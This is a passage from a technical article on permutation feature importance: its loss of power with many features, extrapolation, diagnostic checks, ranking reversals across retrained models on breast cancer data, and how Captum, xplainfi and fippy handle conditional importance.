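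The test loses power when there are many features. Distance adds up differences across all the columns, so shuffling one column among 200 barely changes it. In simulations with 50 to 150 rows and up to 250 features, p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew, whichever distance formula Foote and Krizanc used. To address this, they first combine the features into a few components. They reduced 630 genes from a prostate cancer study to seven components, and the three with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional scores. But this requires training a new forest, and its importance scores describe combinations of genes rather than single genes.

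A large distance shows that the forest is extrapolating, but the extrapolation may still be correct. In the earlier forest, where half the trees predict 2x₁ and half predict 2x₂, the average prediction is right even in the empty corners. A feature with values in the thousands can also dominate the distances unless the analyst rescales the features.

### Simpler checks

An analyst can start by computing both marginal and conditional scores. A difference between them does not by itself mean the model is faulty, but the analyst can estimate how large it should be by predicting the feature from the others. If the other features explain 80% of the feature's variance and the feature's effect is roughly linear, the marginal score should be about five times the conditional one. A ratio of 300, as for ZN, suggests that something else is wrong, either in the model or in the replacement values.

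Plotting the predictions is an even simpler check. Borgonovo and colleagues compared the distribution of the Boston regression's predictions before and after shuffling ZN. Ordinary shuffling produced a long tail of extreme values, which mostly disappeared when they restricted the shuffle. Any prediction far outside the range of real outcomes is suspect. This check works for regressions and networks but not for forests, whose predictions always stay within the range of the training outcomes.

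For other models, the analyst can measure the distance from each shuffled row to its nearest training rows and compare it with the same distance for held-out real rows. The analyst can also train a classifier to tell shuffled rows from real ones. If the classifier does no better than guessing on new rows, shuffling has probably not created many unusual combinations.

Retraining gives a different kind of evidence. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports how often the order of two correlated features reversed across 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data, when ranked by Shapley values:

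| Pair of tumour measurements | Correlation | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

A reversal rate of 50% would mean that the order is random. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concludes that a ranking from a single model can describe that model faithfully and still fail to replicate. Reversals alone do not show whether the models extrapolate differently or divide the weight between near-duplicates differently while predicting equally well everywhere.

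### What current software offers

Unlike the scikit-learn guide, the Captum page on feature permutation has no warning about correlation, and it refers readers to an online textbook for more information. Captum does let users supply their own function in place of the default shuffle, so they could use a conditional sampler. By default, it shuffles each feature once, within the current batch, so scores from small batches can be noisy.

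*xplainfi* warns that marginal methods can mislead when features are dependent, and says the choice of method should depend on the research question and the computing budget. Of the nine R and Python packages it surveys, seven offer ordinary permutation importance, but only two, *xplainfi* itself and the Python package *fippy*, offer model-agnostic conditional importance.

Those two packages agreed closely on ordinary shuffling scores for a bike-sharing data set but gave different conditional scores for the year and for whether a day was a working day. Both used a sampler that assumes normally distributed features, although these two features are categories coded as numbers. The developers of *xplainfi* attribute the disagreement to small differences in how the packages implement that sampler. They consider the sampler a poor choice for such features and used it only because both packages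 had it.
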